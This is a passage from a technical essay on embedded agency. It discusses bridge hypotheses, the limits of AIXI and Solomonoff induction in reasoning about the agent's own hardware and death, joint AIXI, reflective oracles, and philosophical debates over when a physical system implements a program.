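If bridges are required to be too simple, the agent instead concludes that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states. The bridge is then trivial, because the agent experiences whatever exists. This kind of theory is hard to beat in Cai's case, since "CYYM CYYY, then CYCM CYYY over and over" fits the data as well as A does and doesn't mention tiles. It does badly when the data are rich. A camera moving around a room produces a huge variety of images, and a description of the furniture is a much shorter way to predict them than a catalogue of regularities among the images.

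Some physicists would not regard a theory that starts from experience as a failure. Markus Müller's *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024) contrasts the standard method, which is to predict how the world will evolve and then locate oneself in it, with a theory in which the "self" is fundamental and the external world emerges as an approximation. Such a theory needs no bridge hypothesis at the start, but it has to derive the external world, which the standard method assumes.

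The same arithmetic applies to One Button Per World. Suppose a bridge that finds the agent's evidence in agent 2 needs $k$ more bits than one that finds it in agent 1. World 2 then has a likelihood of $2^{-k}$ relative to world 1. Pressing has a positive expected value if this ratio is below 1/50, so six extra bits would be enough. This answer is fragile, since a different programming language could easily change the bridges' lengths by more than six bits.

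The answer also depends on what a bridge can refer to. Suppose agent 2 runs the same program on different hardware. If the bridge maps computations to experiences, including her may add nothing to its length, but if it maps physical materials to experiences, including her may add a great deal. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a 2025 forum post, presents an argument from Solomonoff induction against the computational view of experience, so a preference for short bridges does not clearly favour counting her.

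### Why the bridge should be open to revision

A designer could avoid all this by giving the agent a *bridge axiom*, a fixed rule that it never doubts. Bensinger objects that the designers do not know the correct rule for certain. They are not completely confident in quantum field theory, for example, and preventing the agent from doubting a rule does not make the rule more likely to be correct.

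Suppose Cai's designers install A's bridge as an axiom, but B is true. The fifth group is then CMCM, which A's laws do not allow. The correct explanation is that northern greys look black, but Cai gives that a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. It has to invent new physics in which the northern tile actually turns black. It may find laws that predict every colour and still be permanently wrong about that tile.

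The risk is greater if the agent's hardware changes, because a rule that suited the old hardware may fail for the new. Bensinger's example is an agent that extends its visual cortex onto new hardware and begins to have radically new experiences.

One drawback of revisable bridges is that an agent can always blame the bridge for a failed prediction, as Cai did in moving from B to B+. Only the prior counts against this. Bensinger acknowledges that the approach relies on the hope that a self-modifying agent would be robust enough to update quickly from a mistaken bridge to a better one.

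### Bridges to the agent's own hardware

So far, the bridge has linked the colours Cai experiences to the tiles around it. Cai also pictures itself as a single black tile, but this picture must be incomplete, because a tile has only three possible states, too few to do Cai's reasoning. Either Cai's computations happen outside the grid, or the world has a finer structure than Cai thinks. To predict its own behaviour, Cai needs a bridge between its experiences and whatever computes them.

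People had to discover this link. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, and it took dissection and microscopes to show otherwise. A machine might have an easier task. Bensinger imagines an AI that can decode its visual field into ones and zeros, and then finds through a microscope that its transistors have positive and negative voltages. Even this AI still has to learn whether a positive voltage is a 1 or a 0.

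Bridges of this kind let an agent learn about the world through introspection. If it can sense how much memory it is using, it can infer that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. Other bridges link an experienced decision to a movement, or link one sense to another, as when someone sees yellow whenever they taste a particular chemical.

The agent's picture of itself will be incomplete. Bensinger argues that a mind cannot explicitly represent itself in full, because the representation would have to contain a representation of itself, and so on without end. A commenter replied that a program can contain its complete source code, using a standard trick called quining. Others answered that source code does not include the contents of the machine's memory or the voltages in its circuits. The dispute matters little for bridge hypotheses, since an agent can learn that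 a certain component registers the colours it sees without a complete map of itself.

A good bridge hypothesis also has to cover the agent's destruction. In the comments on his 2014 post, Bensinger wrote that an agent that can die needs a bridge that includes the physical conditions under which it has no experience. The agent must work out these conditions in advance, because it cannot update after it dies, and it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what happened to other machines of the same design. An agent without such a bridge faces the anvil problem, in which it sees no danger in smashing its own hardware.

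### Whether an agent needs a separate bridge

Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" and asks whether an agent could do without them. They look suspiciously dualistic. If a purely physical agent comes to understand itself completely, one might expect its picture of its own experience to become part of its picture of the world.

He answers that we can give up the belief in two kinds of substance and still keep a useful distinction between data and expectations. There is only one universe, but a single way of viewing it isn't necessarily best. Learning requires one process that supplies data, another that holds expectations, and a connection between them. Without hypotheses, Cai would see colours but never expect any. Without colours, it would never change its picture of the grid. If it had both but no bridge between them, the colours it saw would never change its beliefs.

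This argument shows that the data must be connected to the hypotheses somehow, but not that the connection must be a separate hypothesis with its own prior. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that bridges "aren't logically required". Cai could write A and B as computer programs that output predicted colours. Each program would make the same predictions whether or not it had a section labelled "bridge". On this view, a hypothesis is the behaviour of the whole program, and dividing the program into physics and bridge is only a convenient way for some minds to think.

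Another commenter described how AIXI would do this. Suppose the state of the universe at time $t$ is a computable function $S(t)$. AIXI would find $S$ useful for predicting its input, and would combine it with a function $f$ that locates the machine running AIXI and returns the machine's input bits, giving the prediction $f(S(t))$. The function $f$ is a bridge, and AIXI finds it without being told to look for one because $f$ is part of a short program that predicts the data.

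This reply seems right for pure prediction. It also means nobody has to separate the physics from the bridge or choose a value for $\lambda$, since every bit of the program is penalized equally. Cai's designers would only need to let it search over whole programs.

An agent that acts needs more than a prediction of its input. If Cai's goal is to have more grey tiles, it has to evaluate $S(t)$, but a predictor need not keep $S(t)$ separate from $f$, or keep it at all if a shorter program prints the same colours. Cai could rename the tiles cyan, yellow and magenta, but this would not help. Bensinger notes that a hypothesized cyan tile would still be a different thing from a perceived patch of cyan.

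The function $f$ can also go wrong in a way that past data do not reveal. The commenter supposes that the machine stores its input in a row of capacitors. AIXI's $f$ might then return the electric field at certain points in space, which would still have a field after someone removed or destroyed the capacitors. AIXI would keep predicting input from a place where there was no longer a machine. A bridge that followed the capacitors themselves, and returned nothing once they were gone, would have fitted all the earlier data equally well.

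The only approach Bensinger thought might avoid bridges altogether was updateless decision theory (UDT), which does away with updatable hypotheses, though he said he did not understand it well enough to judge. In one commenter's account, a UDT agent knows its own program and tries to prove what the world would be like if that program responded to its inputs in a given way. It would find its transistors in the course of the proof. The same commenter saw it as a large problem that the designers must define the agent's goals in terms of fundamental physics. They know what a paperclip looks like, but not how to describe one at that level, so they would still have to link something familiar from experience to an unfamiliar physical description.

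## What a Solomonoff predictor can believe about itself

AIXI can find a useful bridge without help, because a short program that predicts its input will probably contain one. But AIXI's definition limits what it can believe about the machine it runs on.

### The predictor and the agent built on it

*Solomonoff induction* is a method of predicting a sequence of bits. It uses a universal machine $U$, which can run any program and which writes its output one bit at a time without erasing. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$, and the prediction for the next bit $b$ is a conditional probability:

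$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the asterisk means that any further output may follow $x$. (The sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter one with unread bits added.) As Soares describes it, the predictor discards every program that does not write the observed bit, then predicts with the programs that remain.

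Suppose that some program of $k$ bits writes the whole sequence. No observation rules that program out, so $M(x)$ stays at or above $2^{-k}$ however long $x$ becomes. The predictor can therefore give the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most $k$ times. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves a similar bound for comparisons with any predictor in such a mixture.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that computes the predictor's forecast at each step, then outputs a bit to which the forecast gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor does learn every computable sequence, so no program can compute its predictions.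 A program can only approximate them, and it can't compute how close its approximation is.

AIXI adds actions. At each step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and write percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

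AIXI looks ahead to a horizon $m$, assumes that it will choose well at every later step, and takes the first action of the best plan. The double bar means that a hypothesis takes the actions as given and does not predict them. AIXI's choice is therefore never evidence about which hypothesis is true, so AIXI is a causal decision-maker.

### Worlds that contain the predictor

AIXI is not computable, but all its hypotheses are computable programs. So none of them describes a world in which a machine runs AIXI exactly, and no evidence could convince AIXI that it exists.

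Soares shows that a computable approximation has the same problem. Consider an inductor that tests only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps between observations. Testing them all takes the inductor more than $t$ steps per observation. Any world that contains the inductor has to run it, so that world also needs more than $t$ steps and is not among the hypotheses. The inductor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. There are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, so an inductor that tested them all one by one could need about $10^{301}$ times as many steps as it allows each hypothesis.

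The argument rules out an exact simulation of the inductor's world, but not a rougher hypothesis such as "there is a large, hot computer in this room", which may predict the inductor's input well without simulating the computer. People also know a good deal about their brains without simulating them. Soares's argument shows that an agent inside the world must be able to assign probabilities to hypotheses whose consequences it cannot compute. Solomonoff induction has no method for this, since it evaluates a hypothesis by running it.

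Even a rough hypothesis has trouble with Soares's game Heating Up, in which a heat-sensitive box holds ten prizes. Two agents could both crack the box on their first turn. One already has the solution in memory and stays cool, while the other works it out and overheats. The first should get all ten prizes and the second none. But an environment in AIXI's framework computes the reward from the list of actions, and both agents take the same actions, so no single environment can reward both correctly.

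AIXI could still learn from experience that such boxes tend to self-destruct after hard puzzles, but it would learn this as a fact about boxes and puzzles. It could not evaluate whether a quicker way of thinking would save the prizes, because that requires a hypothesis in which its thinking can vary while its action stays the same, and AIXI's hypotheses vary only the action.

Soares left open which environments embed an algorithm, how to score the algorithm, and what prior to use. The first question is also difficult because the set of environments has to include the real world, and we may be wrong about its physics. The Standard Model of particle physics seems to be computable to any finite precision, but scientists once had equally good reason to think the world was Newtonian. Designers who want an agent to surpass their knowledge of science should not build their own physics into it.

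### Learning about the machine through its inputs

Defenders of AIXI can reply that it doesn't need a special category of beliefs about itself. If its camera passes a mirror, it will see a computer. It can find the computer's circuit diagrams in a filing cabinet, read the machine's temperature from a sensor, and discover that a loose cable makes the picture flicker. A program that represents the computer and the cable predicts the flicker better than one that omits them, so AIXI will learn to represent its machine the same way it represents furniture.

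This defence covers the machine's effect on AIXI's input but not its effect on AIXI's choices. If AIXI found the circuits that compute its next action, knowing their state would not improve its predictions, because its hypotheses already receive the action from outside. AIXI also has no hypothesis in which damage to the circuits would make it choose differently. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter describe this as the belief that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy.

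### The anvil and the missing probability

The *anvil problem* is the best-known example of what can go wrong. In it, AIXI has a body and can drop an anvil on its own hardware. On the usual account, none of AIXI's hypotheses allow its experience to end. It considers only what it might see and how much reward it might get after the anvil lands, so it may drop the anvil to find out what happens.

A designer could add programs that halt, but the prior might still give them too little weight, because a program that halts when the anvil fills the camera's view needs an extra instruction, and AIXI has no past experience of halting to support it. But a program might predict the end without any special instruction. For instance, a bridge that followed AIXI's input capacitors would return nothing once the anvil had crushed them.

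It is also not quite true that AIXI has no hypotheses on which its input ends. The sums above include programs that write some symbols and then run forever without writing another. Because of these programs, the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective probability distribution a *semimeasure*. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

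$$L(h, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h, a_t)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. An agent that receives no percept cannot act again, since its policy has nothing to respond to, so this is a natural definition of death for AIXI. They prove that the missing probability affects AIXI's choices exactly as a chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0 would. AIXI can therefore take death into account without any explicit idea of it.

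Nobody chose the value of 0 for death, and it has a strange consequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment in which action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. If the reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth

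$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the agent stays safe. Now subtract 3 from both rewards. Action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1, and the two policies are worth −2 and −1/3. The agent now prefers the dangerous action. In an environment that never ended, subtracting 3 would lower the value of every policy equally and make no difference. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are positive, it avoids certain death, and if they are all negative, it seeks it.

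AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, also becomes overconfident about its safety as it survives. Let $\mu$ be a risky environment, and let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be a safe version that gives the same relative probabilities to the percepts but never ends. If the chance of death in $\mu$ is 10 percent per step, each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ by 0.9. After twenty steps, even odds have fallen to about 0.12 to 1. Only AIXI's own death would be evidence for $\mu$, and AIXI cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true danger is.

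This doesn't mean that AIXI comes to think it is immortal. If it always takes a safe action and never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence about jumping, so it can go on believing that the fall would kill it. Only an agent that takes risks and survives becomes sure that it is safe. Whether AIXI expects to survive the anvil therefore depends on how its prior divides weight between programs that stop when the anvil lands and programs that continue.

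The death interpretation has critics. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a technical device that lets the theory's class of hypotheses contain a universal member. He asks why, if a binary sequence can encode anything, it shouldn't also encode the end of the universe. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. A program can stop writing because it is stuck in a pointless calculation, which has nothing to do with whether the agent dies.

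They suggest that one could instead interpret the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent would then have a family of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations. They show that AIXI's standard way of valuing policies is also a special case of a rule for such families, so we can't tell from AIXI's behavior which interpretation is right. I think Sterkenburg's question points to the better design. If death matters, the hypotheses should represent it as an event with physical causes.

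### The towel over the camera

AIXI may see no danger in the anvil, and it may also see disaster where there is none, such as when someone throws a towel over its camera. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* observes that "every pixel is black" is a very simple event from the agent's point of view but a very complicated one in terms of particles. Adding the clause "if every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" to a program that predicts AIXI's input correctly might take only 20 bits, because the program already computes the pixels. AIXI would then give the resulting absurd hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the original.

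Ordinary experience doesn't lower that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until the camera goes dark. Without a bridge, a law of physics that described the same event would have to pick out one camera among all the matter in the universe. That could easily take hundreds of bits, which would give the hypothesis negligible weight.

One towel refutes the clause about the first time the pixels go black. It does not refute similar clauses about the second time, or about every pixel going white. There are many such triggers, and many ways in which physics might change after each one. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent like AIXI would be very uncertain about the consequences of events that look simple to it. How uncertain depends on the programming language, since my figure of 20 bits is only an illustration, but the mistake itself is clear. A Cartesian agent treats its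 own sensors as something that the laws of nature might refer to. (Kosoy and Appel's own theory tries to remove this privilege by giving probabilities to physical states and computations instead of inputs.)

A defender can point to the bound on a Solomonoff predictor's errors. If the true program is a kilobyte longer than some rival because it has to locate the agent, the predictor makes at most about a kilobyte's worth of extra mistakes. Kosoy and Appel reply that even a rare mistake may be too harmful for an agent that acts, and that learning to act can take much longer than learning to predict. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it enters the right six-digit password. The password takes about 20 bits to describe, but an agent that tries the codes one by one will need about half a million attempts on average.

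They also point out that a Cartesian agent cannot use its own existence as evidence. People treat their existence as evidence for the theory of evolution, because the theory explains it, and they use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a theory no credit for explaining that existence.

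### Joint AIXI: predicting one's own actions

The most direct repair is to let the agent's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this design in their paper on embeddedness failures and call it *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$. One can write that predictor as a weighted average of probabilistic hypotheses $\nu_i$ with prior weights $w_i$. After a history $h$ and a possible action $a_t$, the weight of each hypothesis is

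$$w_i(h, a_t) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(h a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI is a kind of EDT agent because it treats its own action as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. When joint AIXI considers pressing the button, it weights the hypotheses 9 to 1, whereas AIXI would keep them equal.

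Joint AIXI loses the guarantee that Solomonoff's predictor learns any sequence generated by one of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that none of its hypotheses can perform, so none of them generates the full history. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful general guarantee about such actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In that case joint AIXI can fail to learn an extremely simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. The proof adapts a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which shows that Solomonoff's predictor does not always learn that every second bit repeats the one before. An adversary can use the predictor's forecasts to choose the bits to be copied so that the predictor gives the correct copy a probability clearly below 1 at infinitely many steps. Over time,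 the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the true percepts shrinks to zero.

As a result, joint AIXI's mixture does not *dominate* the standard one. A mixture dominates another if its probabilities never fall below some fixed fraction of the other's. This property underlies proofs that a predictor will learn. AIXI's standard mixture includes the copying environment with some positive weight $c$, so it always gives the true percepts a probability of at least $c$, while joint AIXI's probability for them goes to zero. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that dominates the standard mixture. It conditions each hypothesis on actions as evidence about the next percept, but reweights the hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts.

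Normalization partly fixes this problem. At each step, it divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Normalized joint AIXI learns every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. In the copying environment, it therefore becomes certain of the correct copy, so the original predictor cannot have kept much probability on the wrong bit. The original predictor must have given the correct bit too little probability because its probabilities added up to less than 1. On the death interpretation, joint AIXI would have correctly predicted what it would see if it lived, while infinitely often expecting a substantial chance of death.

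Wyeth and Hutter's negative result rules out the usual proof that joint AIXI learns, but it does not show that joint AIXI fails. The result assumes the worst case, whereas a real joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce the sequences that an adversary would. Wyeth and Hutter therefore do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open whether normalization is enough when the environment involves chance.

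### Reflective oracles

The other approach is to enlarge the class of hypotheses until it includes the agent. It is not enough to let the hypotheses call an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An agent that reasoned about all these hypotheses would need a stronger oracle, so it would again be outside the class.

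Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found an oracle that avoids this regress. It answers questions about machines that can call the same oracle. A question consists of a machine $T$ and a number $p$, and asks whether the probability that $T$ outputs 1 is greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ must satisfy

$$P(T^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 1, \qquad P(T^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 0$$

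If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom prevents paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 and the machine would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer 0 and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, which the oracle can achieve by tossing a fair coin to choose its answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently.

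An agent can then be an ordinary part of its own world model. In their simplest example, a world program runs the agent's program and pays $20 if the output is 0 and $15 if it is 1. The agent has to compare what would happen under each output. It constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected utility of output $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and uses the answer as its action. If $20 has a utility of 1 and $15 a utility of 0.75, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. The world program can contain other agents of the same kind. Each of them can reason about the rest without an endless loop, and together they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

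*Reflective AIXI* uses machines with such an oracle as its hypotheses. These hypotheses can include its own calculations, so it can learn about worlds that contain it, and there is no longer any reason to treat its actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. One reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate its answers ever more closely but can't compute how close it is.

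Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a reflective predictor also learns in the adversarial case. The proof works by constructing a rival hypothesis. For the copying environment, let the rival $\nu$ predict each percept with certainty as a copy of the action, and let it borrow the predictor's own forecasts for the actions. If it takes $K$ bits to describe $\nu$, then the predictor $\xi^O$ gives every history at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. The forecasts for the actions are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

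$$\prod_t \xi^O(e_t \mid h_t, a_t) \;\ge\; 2^{-K}$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$. With $K = 20$, the predictor can give the true percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most twenty times, whatever the adversary does. The same proof is not available for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor. Its forecasts are too hard for its own hypotheses to compute, so they cannot borrow them. Kusum also shows that the reflective predictor learns environments that involve chance, the case that remains open for the ordinary predictor after normalization.

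*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs a different oracle for the same purpose, one that answers questions only about the forecasts of a universal predictor. The predictor averages over all programs that can call the oracle, so the predictor and the oracle are defined in terms of each other. The main technical result is that a consistent pair exists. The paper calls the predictor a *reflective universal inductor*. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", a single program that includes the agent and outputs both the agent's actions and its percepts. The inductor's forecasts converge to the truth in any universe of this class.

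An agent that uses this inductor reasons like an EDT agent. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can reuse code. The prior therefore favours universes in which similar agents act alike, and an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about another's. It cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Its planning is more limited than reflective AIXI's, because the programs may call the oracle only a bounded number of times for each action. Meulemans and colleagues can therefore define optimal plans only for a fixed number of steps ahead.

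Reflective oracles do not solve all the earlier problems. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agents still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. An agent that gets its answers from an oracle never has to choose between thinking longer and staying cool, so reflective oracles do not address Heating Up. A reflective oracle of the 2015 kind also reassigns any missing probability to the possible outputs. This makes the forecasts proper probabilities but removes the quantity that Martin and colleagues interpreted as a chance of death. Reflective AIXI can expect an anvil to kill it only if some hypothesis represents death as an explicit outcome, such as a permanent state with no reward.

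These constructions answer part of Soares's first question, since the class of hypotheses now includes worlds that embed the agent, but they provide no test of which worlds those are. In the universes of Meulemans and colleagues, the output already consists of one agent's actions and percepts in a fixed order. A program that simulated a whole planet would still have to select one body on it and output what that body does and sees, and the theory doesn't determine which bodies would be correct choices.

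## When a physical process counts as an instance of the agent

In the button problems, the agent needs a test of whether agent 2 runs her program. Philosophers of mind have long argued over the more general question of what it takes for a brain or a machine to run a program, because many of them think that having a mind means running the right one.

### A rock that runs any program

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) credits Hilary Putnam with one of the earliest and most influential answers. On this *simple mapping account*, a physical system runs a program if and only if there is a function $f$ from the system's physical states to the program's states such that whenever the system goes from state $p$ to state $p'$, the program goes from $f(p)$ to $f(p')$.

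The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, which warms by one degree at a time from $T$ to $T+3$. The program is a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back in as its next input. If $T$ and $T+2$ stand for 0, and the other two temperatures stand for 1, the rock has computed 0101. But one can match the same four temperatures to other programs just as easily, including the agent in a button problem:

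| Temperature | NOT gate | Agent who presses | Agent who refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 0 | sees a button | sees a button |
| $T+1$ | 1 | calculates the value of pressing | calculates the value of pressing |
| $T+2$ | 0 | gets a positive answer | gets a negative answer |
| $T+3$ | 1 | presses | refrains |

Putnam turned this trick into a general argument, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) restates. Radiation from outside constantly alters an ordinary object, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If A stands for all the states the object passes through in the odd-numbered minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, and B for those in the even-numbered minutes, then the object has run a program that goes ABABABA. Grouping the minutes differently would give a different program. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton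 without inputs (a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them). Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

If this is right, an agent using naturalized induction can rule out only worlds in which nothing happens. In the five-worlds example, two worlds had a likelihood of 0 because they contained no agents. If either of them contains a rock that warms up, it would also contain an instantiation of the agent that observes $o$, and its likelihood would rise to 1.

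### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that a mapping must hold for what would have happened as well as what did happen. For every step from $P$ to $Q in the program, if the system were in a state matching $P$, it would have to move to a state matching $Q$. The rock fails this test because a passing cloud could have stopped it at $T+1$. It also fails because the agent's program specifies what to do if there is no button, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that part. Putnam's mapping reproduces only a *trace*, the series of states in one run.

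This rules out the ordinary rock, but Chalmers shows that slightly more complicated objects still qualify. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on the rock could serve as the dial. The program alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. Let the clock's successive states stand for A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. Every conditional is then true, including those about C and D, even if nobody ever turns the dial. The same method works for any program without inputs.

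A program with inputs is harder to fake with a clock, because the program's next state has to depend on the input and the clock's does not. But one can add an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state for each possible series of inputs, as a video recording does. Each of these states can then stand for the state the program would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for any number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and an input memory, the first machine counts as running the second machine's program, although it does no arithmetic. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive", but accepts that it follows from the definition.

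Chalmers's solution is to treat the program's state as a combination of parts, like the cells of a cellular automaton. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must interact as the program's rules require, whatever combination of states they are in. A system could fake this only if every region kept a record of every other region's history. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. Chalmers thinks that such a system would still not really be running the program and that a further condition should exclude it, but he leaves that condition for later work. He also suspects that his definition is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves its data around, so a part of the program's state may have no fixed region.

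Another worry is whether it should matter what a system would have done. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system at least implements the trace of a program's run. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Cutting a wire that carries no signal during the run changes nothing that actually happens, but it makes some statement about what would have happened false. Maudlin found it implausible that the cut could remove a conscious experience.

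Maudlin's puzzle seems to me a serious problem for theories of consciousness, but less serious for decisions. A wind-up toy might happen to go through the same motions as the agent and press a button at the end. It would press the button even if the agent's program led her not to. An agent who counted the toy as herself would wrongly think she could stop it by choosing not to press.

### Whether there is a fact to find

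Searle thought that a tighter definition could probably exclude his wall but would miss the deeper point. He argued that an observer assigns symbols and programs to a physical system, and that they are not physical features like mass. Chalmers grants that an observer can choose among many descriptions, since most systems run more than one program, but insists that whether a system fits a given description is objective.

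Oesterheld's view is closer to Searle's. He doubts that such matters are objective because there seems to be no way to test whether a physical process implements an algorithm. Two physicists could agree about every particle in agent 2's room, and expect the same reading from every instrument in it, but still disagree about whether she is an instantiation.

Looking through the window in One Button Per World does not test which definition of a program's implementation is correct, because what anyone sees depends only on which world is actual. This is true even though an agent who excludes agent 2 is certain that she will see world 1's star.

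I think Chalmers and Oesterheld may both be largely right. Given a definition of implementation and a particular program, the physical facts usually determine whether agent 2 runs it, but not which definition the agent should use to find herself or which of the many programs that agent 1 runs matters. Chalmers judges definitions partly by whether they separate computers from rocks in the way we expect. This test is reasonable for rocks but helps little with near-copies, because we have no firm expectations about them. Philosophers also continue to change their definitions. According to *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, Gualtiero Piccinini has moved from the "mechanistic" framework he defended in 2015 to a "robust mapping account". Oesterheld's response was to look for a decision theory that avoids the question.

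### Correlated output

Oesterheld also considered a more practical criterion, under which a process implements a program to the extent that the process's results correlate with the program's output. This criterion requires no mapping of internal states, and it suits a decision-maker, who mainly wants to know what else will happen if her program outputs "press".

Oesterheld's main objection is that processes with the same output can work very differently inside. His example is two standard ways to sort a list. *Insertion sort* takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, it produces 2, 4, then 2, 3, 4, then 1, 2, 3, 4. *Merge sort* splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both methods give the same output for every list, but they make different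 comparisons in a different order, and insertion sort can take far more steps on a long list. Oesterheld says, with scare quotes, that they have very different "subjective experiences".

Like any other difference between the agents, this one can guide the agent's choice only if she can detect it in herself, for instance by noticing how much memory she is using or how long she has been thinking. The objection is therefore strongest for someone who thinks an experience depends on more than the agent could ever report.

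Oesterheld's other objection is mathematical. Bayes' rule needs one number, the likelihood of the agent's evidence in world 2, and the relation between two uncertain outputs is not one number. Suppose that the program's output and agent 2's action are related in one of these two ways:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are "press" | 45% | 0% |
| Only the program's output is "press" | 5% | 5% |
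| Only agent 2's action is "press" | 5% | 5% |
| Neither is "press" | 45% | 90% |

The program and agent 2 agree 90 percent of the time in both cases. In case 1, learning that the program outputs "press" raises the probability that agent 2 presses from 50 to 90 percent. In case 2, it lowers that probability from 5 percent to 0. The rate of agreement therefore can't serve as the likelihood. The quantity $\Delta$ from One Button Per Agent is 0.8 in case 1 and about −0.05 in case 2, so it distinguishes them, but it can't serve as the likelihood either because a likelihood can't be negative.

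Oesterheld notes that one could treat implementation as all or nothing and require perfect correlation. A machine that makes one random error in a million runs would then not count as running its own program. The standard would also count a lamp wired to light up whenever the agent presses a button, although nobody would say the agent might be the lamp.

### Four standards for a near-copy

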